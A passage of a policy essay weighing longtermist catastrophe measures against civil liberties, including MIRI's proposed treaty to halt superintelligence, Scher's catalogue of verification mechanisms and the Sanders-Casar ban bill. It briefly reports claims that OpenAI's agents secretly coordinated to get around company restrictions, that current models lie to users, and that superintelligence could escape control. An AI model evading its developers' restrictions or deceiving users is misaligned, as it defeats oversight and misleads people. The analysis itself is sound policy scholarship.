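Their main proposal would change how the government manages its own risks. Units of two to six civil servants would take charge of particular dangers, such as a long failure of the electricity grid. A national Chief Risk Officer would check the departments' plans, and an independent institute would audit the whole system. This would cost £8.3 million a year. A "red team" to look for weaknesses in the government's plans would cost another £800,000. The most expensive item, at £35 million a year, was free computing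 for AI safety research and socially useful AI. The annual items with a price add up to about £53 million, or roughly 80 pence per resident. Covid-19 cost the British government more than £300 billion in 2020 alone.

Apart from DNA screening, these measures would subject officials, rather than citizens, to oversight. A critic worried about unaccountable rule could still question the role of the Chief Risk Officer, an unelected official who would assign risks to ministers and hold them to account. The institute would answer to Parliament, but ideally it would be funded by an endowment, so later governments couldn't cut its budget. That would protect its independence but remove one of the usual ways to restrain a public body. Losing that check seems acceptable because the institute could only advise.

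By July 2026 the government had adopted several similar ideas. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a red team had tested the government's assessment of 23 emergency capabilities, and officials had piloted independent panels to examine plans for the worst crises. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) was the UK Government's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. The UK still has no national Chief Risk Officer, although five English areas are getting local "Chief Resilience Officers". The Cabinet Office attributes its reforms to inquiries and exercises, so it is hard to say how much the think tank influenced them.

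### The American catastrophe law

In 2022 two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill on disasters that could set back or destroy civilization. The bill did not pass the Senate on its own, but Congress included a revised version in that year's defense act. Longtermists welcomed the law, but it is weaker evidence of what they want than *Future Proof* because senators from both parties sponsored it.

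*Senate Report 117-254* says the original bill would have U.S. federal agencies assess the risks, judge whether the government could keep working through each kind of catastrophe, and write a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs. The enacted law kept these main tasks and requires an exercise to test the strategy. It did not fund a large stockpile, so its direct costs are mainly research and officials' time.

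*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) carried out the first task at RAND, a research institute that often works for the government. It examined AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and it doesn't treat every danger as a threat to human survival. An AEI commentary points out that it describes the risks from climate change as local and regional rather than existential. An assessment that can reduce alarm as well as raise it is some protection against the misuse that Cremer and Kemp feared.

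The law gives officials no new power to ration food, seize property or restrict movement. But its review of continuity plans touches on emergency orders that officials have drafted since the 1950s for a president to sign after a nuclear attack or similar disaster. Declassified records show that early versions provided for censorship and for detaining people whom officials considered dangerous. The current drafts are secret, so although a review could lead officials to narrow them or to add powers, the public would probably not find out which. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the president to show the drafts to a committee.

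### Food without sunlight

Soot from a large nuclear war, or sulfur from a huge volcanic eruption, could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that has received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, studies how to prevent such a famine.

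Its researchers want governments to plan to move hardy crops to warmer places, give animal feed to people, and convert paper mills to make sugar from wood. Factories could also grow edible bacteria on natural gas. Florian Jehn and colleagues, several of them at ALLFED, calculated in 2024 that seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45 percent of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. People could eat only part of the seaweed, so the rest would replace animal feed and crops grown for fuel. ALLFED's researchers have modeled the cost of research, plans and pilot projects at around $100 million, far less than storing years of food for everyone would cost.

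These preparations involve no surveillance, but carrying out the plan might require a great deal of coercion. For example, a country might have enough stored food for six months of normal consumption, damaged farms that still supply 30 percent of what people usually eat, and new factories that will close the gap after a year. If everyone who can afford it eats normally, the stores run out after about eight and a half months, leaving the country with 30 percent of its usual food for more than three months. If the government rations food from the first day, people can eat 80 percent of the normal amount all year. If seaweed and other new foods supplied another 20 percent from the fifth month onward, the year-round ration could rise to 93 percent.

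Preparation makes rationing milder but does not remove the need for it. The government might also have to stop farmers from feeding grain to cattle and take over private mills. It would be better to decide beforehand who may give such orders and what compensation owners receive.

Governments have adopted little of this program, although some keep food reserves for older reasons. Finland holds at least six months' supply of grain in case of war or blockade. ALLFED has helped researchers draft a plan for Argentina, a major food exporter that might still have a harvest when northern countries did not.

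### Masks, cleaner air and lockdowns

Longtermist donors have also funded work on equipment that would slow any airborne disease. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, promotes reusable respirators and far-ultraviolet lamps, which kill airborne germs in occupied rooms. The lamps' light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, hardly penetrates living skin, but it can produce ozone, so researchers are still studying how to use it safely. In a 2022 experiment by Ewan Eadie and colleagues, such lamps reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98 percent, even as a machine kept releasing more.

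Governments could pay for trials, set standards for indoor air and buy respirators for essential workers. At an assumed $30 each, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $1.5 billion. Adoption has been limited. An American engineering society published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but it is binding only if a government or building owner adopts it. A US health research agency began funding work on healthier indoor air in 2024.

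Supporters hope such equipment would make lockdowns less necessary. Ord and colleagues observe that the available responses to a new disease are either fast, like closing schools, or highly effective, like vaccines, but not both. Equipment could help by reducing how much other measures have to achieve. For example, if each infected person would infect three others, a country has to prevent more than two-thirds of infections to make the outbreak shrink. If masks and lamps prevented half, each patient would infect 1.5 people, and other measures would have to prevent just over a third of the remaining infections.

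That might allow a country to keep its schools open. But many infections happen at home, where lamps in public places don't help, and people may refuse to wear respirators. A government that made respirators compulsory would be replacing one restriction with another, though a much milder one.

Ord and colleagues fault Britain for having had a pandemic strategy with no plan for a lockdown, which a critic could also quote against them. Asking for a plan doesn't mean favoring a lockdown, and ministers who improvise may restrict more than they need to. Still, a government with a plan might lock down sooner, so the plan should include the conditions for lifting restrictions.

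### Emergency powers inside the plans

British law already gives ministers most of the powers that a plan for a severe catastrophe would need. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make regulations to confiscate property, with or without compensation, and to ban travel or gatherings. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations can't introduce conscription, ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act.

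These safeguards did little during Covid-19 because ministers didn't use the 2004 act. They imposed the first lockdown in England under a public health law that let restrictions run for up to 28 sitting days before Parliament voted. Safeguards in one emergency law offer limited protection if the government can choose another law with weaker ones. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing the 2004 act and expects to report in March 2027.

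Because of threats from hostile states, the British government is also reviving its "War Books", the manuals for the transition to war that it abandoned in 2004. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* describes earlier editions with step-by-step instructions for evacuation and rationing. The strongest pressure to plan for rationing in Britain therefore comes from national defense, not from longtermists.

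| Question | *Future Proof* | US catastrophe law | Food plan after a loss of sunlight | UK emergency regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Government departments; buyers of synthetic DNA | Federal agencies | Nobody beforehand; food suppliers and households under rationing | Whoever the regulations name |
| What is collected | Evidence of readiness; DNA orders | Assessments of risks and plans | Food stocks; perhaps ration records | Whatever the regulations require |
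| What triggers it | Nothing for audits; an order for DNA screening | Nothing, since reviews are routine | A collapse in harvests | A serious emergency |
| What officials can forbid or seize | Unscreened DNA orders | Nothing new | Food, feed and factories, if the law allows | Travel, gatherings and property |
| Who reviews it, and when it ends | Parliament; no end date | Congress; no end date | Depends on national law | Parliament and the courts; 30 days, renewable |

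The Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked for new emergency powers in a September 2025 report with 34 proposals on AI. According to Nathan Gevao's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the main proposals would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in a crisis. The Centre's Tommy Shaffer Shane told TIME that Britain should prepare for a world with "more dangerous models more widely deployed" than it would like, since strict rules on the models themselves seemed unlikely.

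This weakens the claim that resilience replaces coercion. The Centre would leave companies freer before an accident but give officials stronger powers after one. These powers fit the libertarian prediction, although they would apply to companies rather than the whole population. They could also cut off a model's lawful users, so the law would need a short time limit and quick access to a judge. The government had not introduced the promised AI bill by December 2026.

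### Kemp's "stomp reflex"

Luke Kemp, who wrote *Democratising Risk* with Cremer, argues in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) that leaders in a crisis turn to surveillance, troops and wider authority more out of habit and self-interest than need. If he is right, better masks could make a lockdown unnecessary, but a government that wanted one might still impose it.

By his count, 124 countries declared a state of emergency during Covid-19 in 2020. Thirty-two used their armed forces or military rules to enforce restrictions, 22 used surveillance drones and 13 shut down the internet. He cites a review that compared 20 kinds of response to the virus and ranked police and army action, surveillance and the declaration of an emergency among the seven least effective. Another study he cites found that natural disasters killed more people where constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers,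 after allowing for the disasters' severity.

The first finding is more useful because it suggests that a government could leave out some of the harshest measures and lose little protection. The second doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, because countries with strong executives may also have had worse buildings or more corrupt officials. Kemp's long-run figures are harder to interpret. About 30 countries were under a state of emergency in 1978 and 70 in 1986, but his figure of 147 for 1996 counts countries that *could* declare one.

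Kemp credits lockdowns with saving millions of lives, but he wants governments to act openly and suggests that juries of citizens could help decide on restrictions. His model is Taiwan, which had recorded only ten Covid deaths by April 2021 and worked with volunteer programmers to show where masks were in stock. But Taiwan also used phone signals to check that people stayed in quarantine, so its success doesn't show that a country can contain a pandemic without surveillance.

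His history also supports carefully limited powers. Roman dictators served for at most six months while the Senate controlled the money, and the Romans appointed 95 of them in about 300 years with little abuse. American legislatures have also taken powers back. All 50 governors used sweeping emergency measures during Covid-19. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, recounts that many state legislatures then stripped governors of authority, and he thinks the legislatures went too far.

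### Speaking for people not yet born

Some longtermists want government institutions to represent future generations. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), a philosophy paper rather than a bill, Tyler John and William MacAskill argue that elections reward politicians for quick results. They propose government research institutes on the long term, formal estimates of how new laws would affect people in the future, and assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to consider those people's interests. Their most ambitious proposal is a house of the legislature devoted to future generations.

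*Future Proof* proposes a much smaller reform in the same spirit, a cut in the discount rate the British Treasury uses to count future benefits for less than present ones. The rate was 3.5 percent a year in 2021. About half a percentage point of that reflects simple impatience, which Ord and colleagues would remove. A benefit worth £1 million in 30 years counts as about £356,000 today at 3.5 percent, and about £412,000 at 3 percent. The change would favor long-lasting projects, but benefits in the distant future would still count for much less than present ones.

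Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that owed little to longtermists. The commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations, which those bodies must follow unless they have a good reason not to. The commissioner can't veto anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport. Elected ministers cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost as well as the environment.

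The main objection is that such institutions dilute the power of living voters. People who don't exist can't choose their representatives or correct them, so anyone can claim to speak for them. One member of a future-generations house might demand faster economic growth and another slower growth, both in the name of the same unborn people. The objection resembles Sankar's complaint about a vanguard with special insight into humanity's future.

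Defenders reply that today's voters already make decisions for people who have no vote, for instance by leaving them debts or nuclear waste. Democracies also limit majorities through courts and constitutions. The reply works well for advisers like the Welsh commissioner, whom voters' representatives can overrule. It is much weaker for a legislative house with a veto, because judges have a written text to apply, while such a house would be applying the interests of future people, which are open to almost any interpretation. Israel's parliament created a commission in 2001 that could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills. Many legislators thought it interfered too much, and parliament let it lapse after one five-year term.

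## International coordination and the proposed treaty to halt superintelligence

A national law can't bind a laboratory in another country, so people who fear advanced AI also want international agreements. Much of the work on such agreements concerns modest measures, such as notice of large training runs. MIRI, a California nonprofit whose leaders argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, has gone much further and drafted a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would restrict what some scientists may study, teach and publish.

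### What rival governments could check

If the United States and China agreed to test powerful models before releasing them widely, neither would trust the other to comply, so each would need a way to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines rules of this kind and describes six layers of checks. Some use security features inside AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them. Others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Three of the five authors worked at RAND, which has received Open Philanthropy grants.

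*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes how governments could install special-purpose hardware in data centers and build one data center that both sides have inspected. Computers there could check whether a country had followed a rule without revealing its secrets to the other side. The report describes worse prospects for detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, which face severe political obstacles.

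Interest in such checks extends well beyond longtermists. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations scientific advisory board, also treats computing power as one of the most promising things to inspect. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The same week, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

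MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement describes a modest first stage in which the United States and China would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems, give notice of major training runs, and test verification methods together.

These steps would mostly reveal facts about governments, companies and hardware. The only step that might affect individuals is for each country to begin tracking domestic AI research, and MIRI doesn't specify how closely. MIRI presents all of these steps as a plausible way to reach the full agreement.

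### Limits on training and on chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, sets out the agreement article by article. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders. The two texts are broadly similar but differ on several points that matter for civil liberties.

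The companion draft has a disclaimer that its writers are not policymakers and that the text is illustrative. Scher and colleagues also call their draft an example, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. But they argue that it is worth pursuing despite its costs, so it is good evidence of what MIRI wants, even though no government has taken it up. It is weaker evidence about longtermism, because MIRI's case doesn't depend on longtermism.

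They argue that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and that no other industry would be allowed to impose such a risk. They add that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably do what its makers intend. If one country stopped alone, they say, others would soon catch up, so the halt must cover the whole world and might have to last for decades.

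The agreement would control training by its size:

| Computing used for training | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | 16 H100 chips running for about a week |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it | The hypothetical university laboratory, with 64 H100s for 30 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | The hypothetical start-up and frontier company |

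The frontier company, with its 150,000 chips, would reach the limit in less than five hours. The agreement would cap retraining of older models at 10²³ FLOP, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban that way. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The university laboratory's experience would show how far the rules extend beyond large AI companies:

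1. The university would declare its 64 chips within 120 days. It might have to move them to a larger, monitored data center and use them remotely.
2. Before training a model of the planned size, it would submit its code and an estimate of the computing, and let officials examine all its data under supervision.
3. Inspectors representing the United States and China would come to the data center. Both sides would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse.
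4. The laboratory could use only training techniques on an approved list.
5. An international technical body could pause the training if it saw worrying behavior.

Under the companion draft, which is less strict on this one point, the laboratory could go ahead if the international agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could keep extending the deadline.

Even weather forecasters might need permission under the treaty. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, used up to twice the amount of computing at which monitoring would begin. The technical body could exempt safe uses, and Scher and colleagues mention medical technology and self-driving vehicles as candidates, but developers would depend on the body's willingness to grant exemptions.

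The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would not affect a person with a few old game consoles, though MIRI notes that a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that someone with 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP using fast, low-precision arithmetic, or about five years using the slower arithmetic assumed for the hypothetical developers.

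Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared clusters through sales records, electricity use, mandatory reports and interviews with technicians. At declared sites, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure the chips' power use. They could also require a way to switch the chips off remotely.

Private companies could still own large data centers, but they would have to turn off the chips if inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing. A hospital or publisher that rented computing there could lose its service without having broken any rule.

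### A ban on research

Restricting chips would not be enough if scientists kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict that research too, though they admit this is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

The ban would cover significant improvements in training general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across unmonitored sites, better AI chips and better ways of making them. An international office would decide which projects to forbid and which to let continue under monitoring. No country could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish the forbidden work. Research on AI for specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

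The companion draft's definition is wider and includes research into any approach to AI other than machine learning, the method behind today's leading models. It could cover a mathematician's new theory of machine reasoning, even if the work used no specialized chips. Neither text automatically bans all such work, because the office could allow it under supervision.

Each government would set penalties strong enough to deter violations. A footnote to the companion draft suggests that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The same article, Article IX, lists ways to check that scientists are complying. One is to monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighboring fields. Scher and colleagues' version mentions only their employment status, but it would also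 let American and Chinese officials interview the researchers, and a researcher's own government could supervise the interview.

The companion draft would let officials track where a scientist works and where she goes because of her former expertise, even if she has left her AI company to teach statistics and nobody suspects her of anything. None of the American AI bills or DNA-screening rules would have officials track a named person's movements.

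Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because so few people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. They estimate the number at thousands or tens of thousands, including about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. If only these people were monitored, the scheme would fall short of mass surveillance, because it would cover one profession rather than a whole population.

But the text doesn't set such a limit, and "adjacent areas" could be broad. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main hardware companies, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues offer these as higher estimates, not as lists of people to monitor. They do say governments could extend monitoring to engineers who design and manufacture chips, but they think watching the companies might be cheaper.

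The treaty proposal's precedent for monitoring employment is the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. It worked mainly by giving the scientists other work. A treaty could similarly pay AI researchers to move into permitted work, which would intrude on them much less than tracking their movements.

The ban on publishing would face a separate obstacle in American courts. Scher has acknowledged elsewhere that the government would have to overcome a strong presumption against censoring research before publication.

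### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing such a ban. Research is harder to detect than a large training run. According to a study Scher cites, developers could have used fewer than eight H100 chips to produce about half of the innovations in two leading models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors would therefore have to learn what people were doing as well as where the chips were.

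Some of the mechanisms would hardly trouble a civil libertarian. Governments could reward and protect whistleblowers, explain the rules to researchers, or have several employees of a company sign a statement that it was doing no forbidden work. Others are much more intrusive:

- Inspectors could oversee software that monitored researchers' work devices, and require some researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones.
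- Researchers could have to register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing them.
- Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, and police could run sting operations.
- Officials could give researchers lie-detector tests, although Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown these to be reliable for screening.
- Software could examine the prompts people send to AI models, and the models' answers, for signs of forbidden research.

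The last of these would affect far more people than the others. A model that can help with AI research can also help a student with an essay or a patient with a worrying symptom, and software can't distinguish these uses without examining the conversation. Scher writes that the check would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chips. Applying it to popular chatbots would be mass surveillance, even if no official read most of the conversations, because it would routinely inspect the private communications of a large part of the population without suspecting anyone in particular.

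The idea is less extreme than it first appears. AI companies already use similar software to catch people seeking help with biological weapons. Scher wants the checks to protect privacy by default and involve a human reviewer only when necessary. Inspectors might need to see only whether the software was running and what it had flagged.

If a service handled a billion prompts a day and the software wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, it would still produce 10,000 false alarms a day. Almost everyone it flagged would be innocent, since very few people can do the forbidden research. By the standards the European Court of Human Rights applied to British interception, a government would need independent approval and supervision for such a system.

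The catalogue of 28 mechanisms isn't a request to any government, and the full list isn't MIRI's program. MIRI describes the paper as early work, and Scher says some of the mechanisms may prove undesirable on closer inspection. He warns that bad actors could use them for "political repression" and "surveillance overreach".

They could fairly cite the inspection of prompts, however, because Scher names automated code review and monitoring of what AI models are doing as the best methods for organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors. He also expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps all of it, which would make following individual scientists less useful and inspecting what everyone asks AI to do more useful. He points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. This is true of an AI agent working alone in a laboratory,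 but inspecting a chatbot's records also means monitoring the people who use it.

### Who would decide, and who could use force

In Scher and colleagues' version, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, and it could later admit other powerful countries. The council would appoint the head of the technical body, who could immediately change the limits on training, chips and research if delay posed a security risk. Those changes would expire after 30 days unless the council approved them.

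The companion draft spreads power more widely. Every country that joined would have a vote at an annual conference. A 15-member council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, and would make most decisions by majority. This arrangement would be slower, but it would give a small country some influence over the rules its scientists had to follow. Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because they think a workable agreement must reflect where power over AI lies.

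Nationalist critics have a strong case, because the agreement would let a Chinese inspector stop a training run at an American university. American inspectors could likewise stop Chinese runs, but the United States would still give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues admit.

Inspectors could also demand entry to a suspected secret site. Once the council unanimously approved the inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to let them in. In the meantime, officials from a member country could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a comparable procedure, but the American law that implements it requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry. A civil libertarian would want any AI treaty to include the same protection.

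Countries outside the agreement would face the harshest measures. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. If sanctions failed or there was no time to try them, a single member could sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities on "credible evidence" that it was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The clause would permit the kind of attack on data centers that Yudkowsky argued for in *Time*, but it adds limits that his article lacked.

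The limits have a serious gap because the council that reviews each attack could act only if all its members agreed. If the United States or China carried out an attack, it could apparently block a finding against itself. The companion draft's majority vote would be a better safeguard, although a powerful country might ignore the result.

The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. Most international lawyers confine that right to an armed attack that has begun or is imminent, and training a model is not an armed attack. A treaty can't take away the rights of countries that refuse to sign it. The Security Council could authorize force, but Britain, France or Russia could veto it.

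A country couldn't easily escape the treaty's restrictions by withdrawing. Under the companion draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that time. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, members could still attack it. This resembles Bostrom's suggestion that a superpower could impose a remedy on everybody else, though here the remedy would apply to chips and research.

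### Whether the alternative would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues admit that centralizing AI hardware, monitoring training and tracking researchers are "elements that could be misused for authoritarian abuse", but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history with little public oversight, and they might never have to give up that power.

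The reply is strong against critics on the left who fear rule by technology billionaires, because halting the race would deny those billionaires the means to rule. The reply also gives civil libertarians a reason to compare dangers instead of treating every new government power as a loss.

The case for the agreement as a protection against tyranny depends on how likely superintelligence is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will build one under present policies, and a 20 percent chance that a small group would then hold lasting power, which makes the risk of tyranny 10 percent. If the agreement removed that risk but carried a 5 percent risk of comparable abuse, it would be the safer choice. A reader who puts the chance of superintelligence at 5 percent would start with a 1 percent risk of tyranny, and on this ground should reject the agreement.

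This reply is also in some tension with MIRI's main argument. MIRI thinks that a superintelligence built with present methods would most likely escape everyone's control, in which case nobody could use it to rule. The fear of a small ruling group matters more to people who think the technical problem of controlling it can be solved. A halt would guard against both outcomes, so the two arguments don't contradict each other, but they can't both be given full weight.

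The comparison also leaves out policies that could limit the power of AI companies without tracking scientists, such as competition law, outside audits or public control of the most capable systems. Scher and colleagues reject milder plans because they think such plans would not prevent superintelligence. They may be right to do so if prevention is the only acceptable goal, but their argument doesn't show that milder plans would lead to tyranny.

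The treaty's proponents are least convincing about safeguards. They cite the US government's extensive surveillance, including of Americans, as precedent, but many people object to that surveillance, so it hardly shows that more would be safe. They also suggest narrow authority, transparency and control by several countries. But China, whose government imprisons peaceful critics, would be one of the two countries initially in charge, and the technical body would have to give both of them all the information it received. The Chinese government could use that information to target a Chinese scientist for reasons unrelated to AI.

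The agreement does offer such a scientist some help. It requires governments to protect people who report violations in good faith, and to offer them and their families asylum. A scientist can also ask the research office whether a project is allowed. But only governments can use the dispute procedure, so a researcher wrongly barred from a project or wrongly monitored would have to rely on the courts at home, if those courts were independent.

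| Question | MIRI's agreement | Strongest checks in Scher's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Owners of large chip clusters, chip makers, and thousands to tens of thousands of researchers | Also anyone who uses a capable AI model on monitored chips |
| What is collected | Chips' locations and use, training code and data, and researchers' employment; their whereabouts in the companion draft | Prompts and answers, activity on work devices, and intercepted communications |
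| What triggers it | The number of chips, the size of a training run, or a person's field of work | Use of a monitored chip, work in a sensitive field, or suspicion of a secret project |
| What officials can forbid or seize | Large training runs, some research, teaching and publishing, and unmonitored clusters; members can attack facilities abroad | Nothing beyond the agreement, since these are ways to enforce it |
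| Who reviews it, and when it ends | The United States and China, with a conference every three years; it lasts until the danger has passed | Scher leaves the design of the authority open |

The agreement partly fits Torres's prediction. It would set up an international authority in advance, and members could use force against countries that refused to cooperate. It would not put everybody under surveillance, though one of the checks that Scher favors could come close to doing so. Its restrictions on research fit the libertarian prediction even better, because a scientist could go to prison for work that used no dangerous material and harmed nobody.

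The provision for ending the halt is vague. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end after years of successful research on controlling AI, once experts agreed that the methods worked. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power first. Each condition is reasonable, but together they could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. An agreement that expired after a fixed time unless legislatures renewed it would be easier to reconcile with democratic government, but less stable, since a country that expected the halt to end might secretly prepare for it.

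### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed a permanent national ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled the bill on September 23. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

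*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a bill with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A government department would monitor the most capable systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban.

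Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is the kind of law that libertarian critics expect, but the evidence linking it to longtermist organizations is thin. The announcement names no organization that supports the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the supporters included experts and employees of AI companies, among them Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself and feared an "existential catastrophe". The Alliance for Secure AI, which had welcomed the FRONTIER Act, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban, according to Roll Call.

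Longtermist-funded groups had helped spread the idea. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Sanders himself speaks of "Big Tech oligarchs", new biological weapons and AI systems that have already escaped their makers' control, and doesn't appeal to the distant future.

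The sharpest objection is that the bill would criminalize building or running AI that already exists. Besides superintelligence, it would ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI in use today has the banned traits.

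The sponsors' announcement supports this reading, since it describes OpenAI's agents secretly coordinating to get around the company's restrictions and people using AI to create new viruses. Scher and colleagues, who want a separate ban, also report that current models lie to their users. If the capacity to deceive is enough to make a model illegal, then probably no leading model would be legal.

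The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released before the bill itself, defines it to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes the leading models of 2026. Reports on the bill three weeks later describe the test as exceeding human ability. That is narrower, but a court would still have to decide which humans and which tasks to use for comparison.

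Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and its sponsors seem to expect companies to repair some systems instead of scrapping them, since the department could supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Prosecutors might also ignore trivial cases, but a person who faces 20 years in prison shouldn't have to rely on their restraint. MIRI's thresholds are harsh and may be badly chosen, but a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run would exceed them, while nobody can be as sure whether the finished model will be able to deceive.

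Other critics object to the ban's length and scope. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calls the ban a "profound mistake" that would give up medical and economic benefits (*Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness*, 2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus is harder to dismiss as an industry ally, because he asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he still supports an agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban that the United States would impose on itself alone.

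The bill would regulate developers without requiring the government to watch the public, so it gives Torres's prediction little support. It had not become law by early December 2026, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

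## Whether mild measures would lead to harsh ones

A critic can agree that a reporting rule is mild and still oppose it for fear that it will lead to a harsher one. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) takes this kind of argument seriously in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He defines a slippery slope as a situation in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will make a decision you oppose. Being able to tell the two decisions apart doesn't help much, because later voters, legislators and judges may draw the line somewhere else. Volokh describes several ways one measure can lead to another, and some fit the longtermist proposals much better than others.

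### Computing limits that have to shrink

Some rules spread because they stop working unless they cover more people. In Volokh's hypothetical example, a lightly enforced ban on marijuana might lead some voters who would have preferred no ban to support harsh enforcement, because they dislike seeing people flout the law. A limit on computing faces similar pressure because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

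MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To go on preventing the same capability, the limit would have to fall just as fast:

limit after *t* years = 16 ÷ (yearly rate)ᵗ

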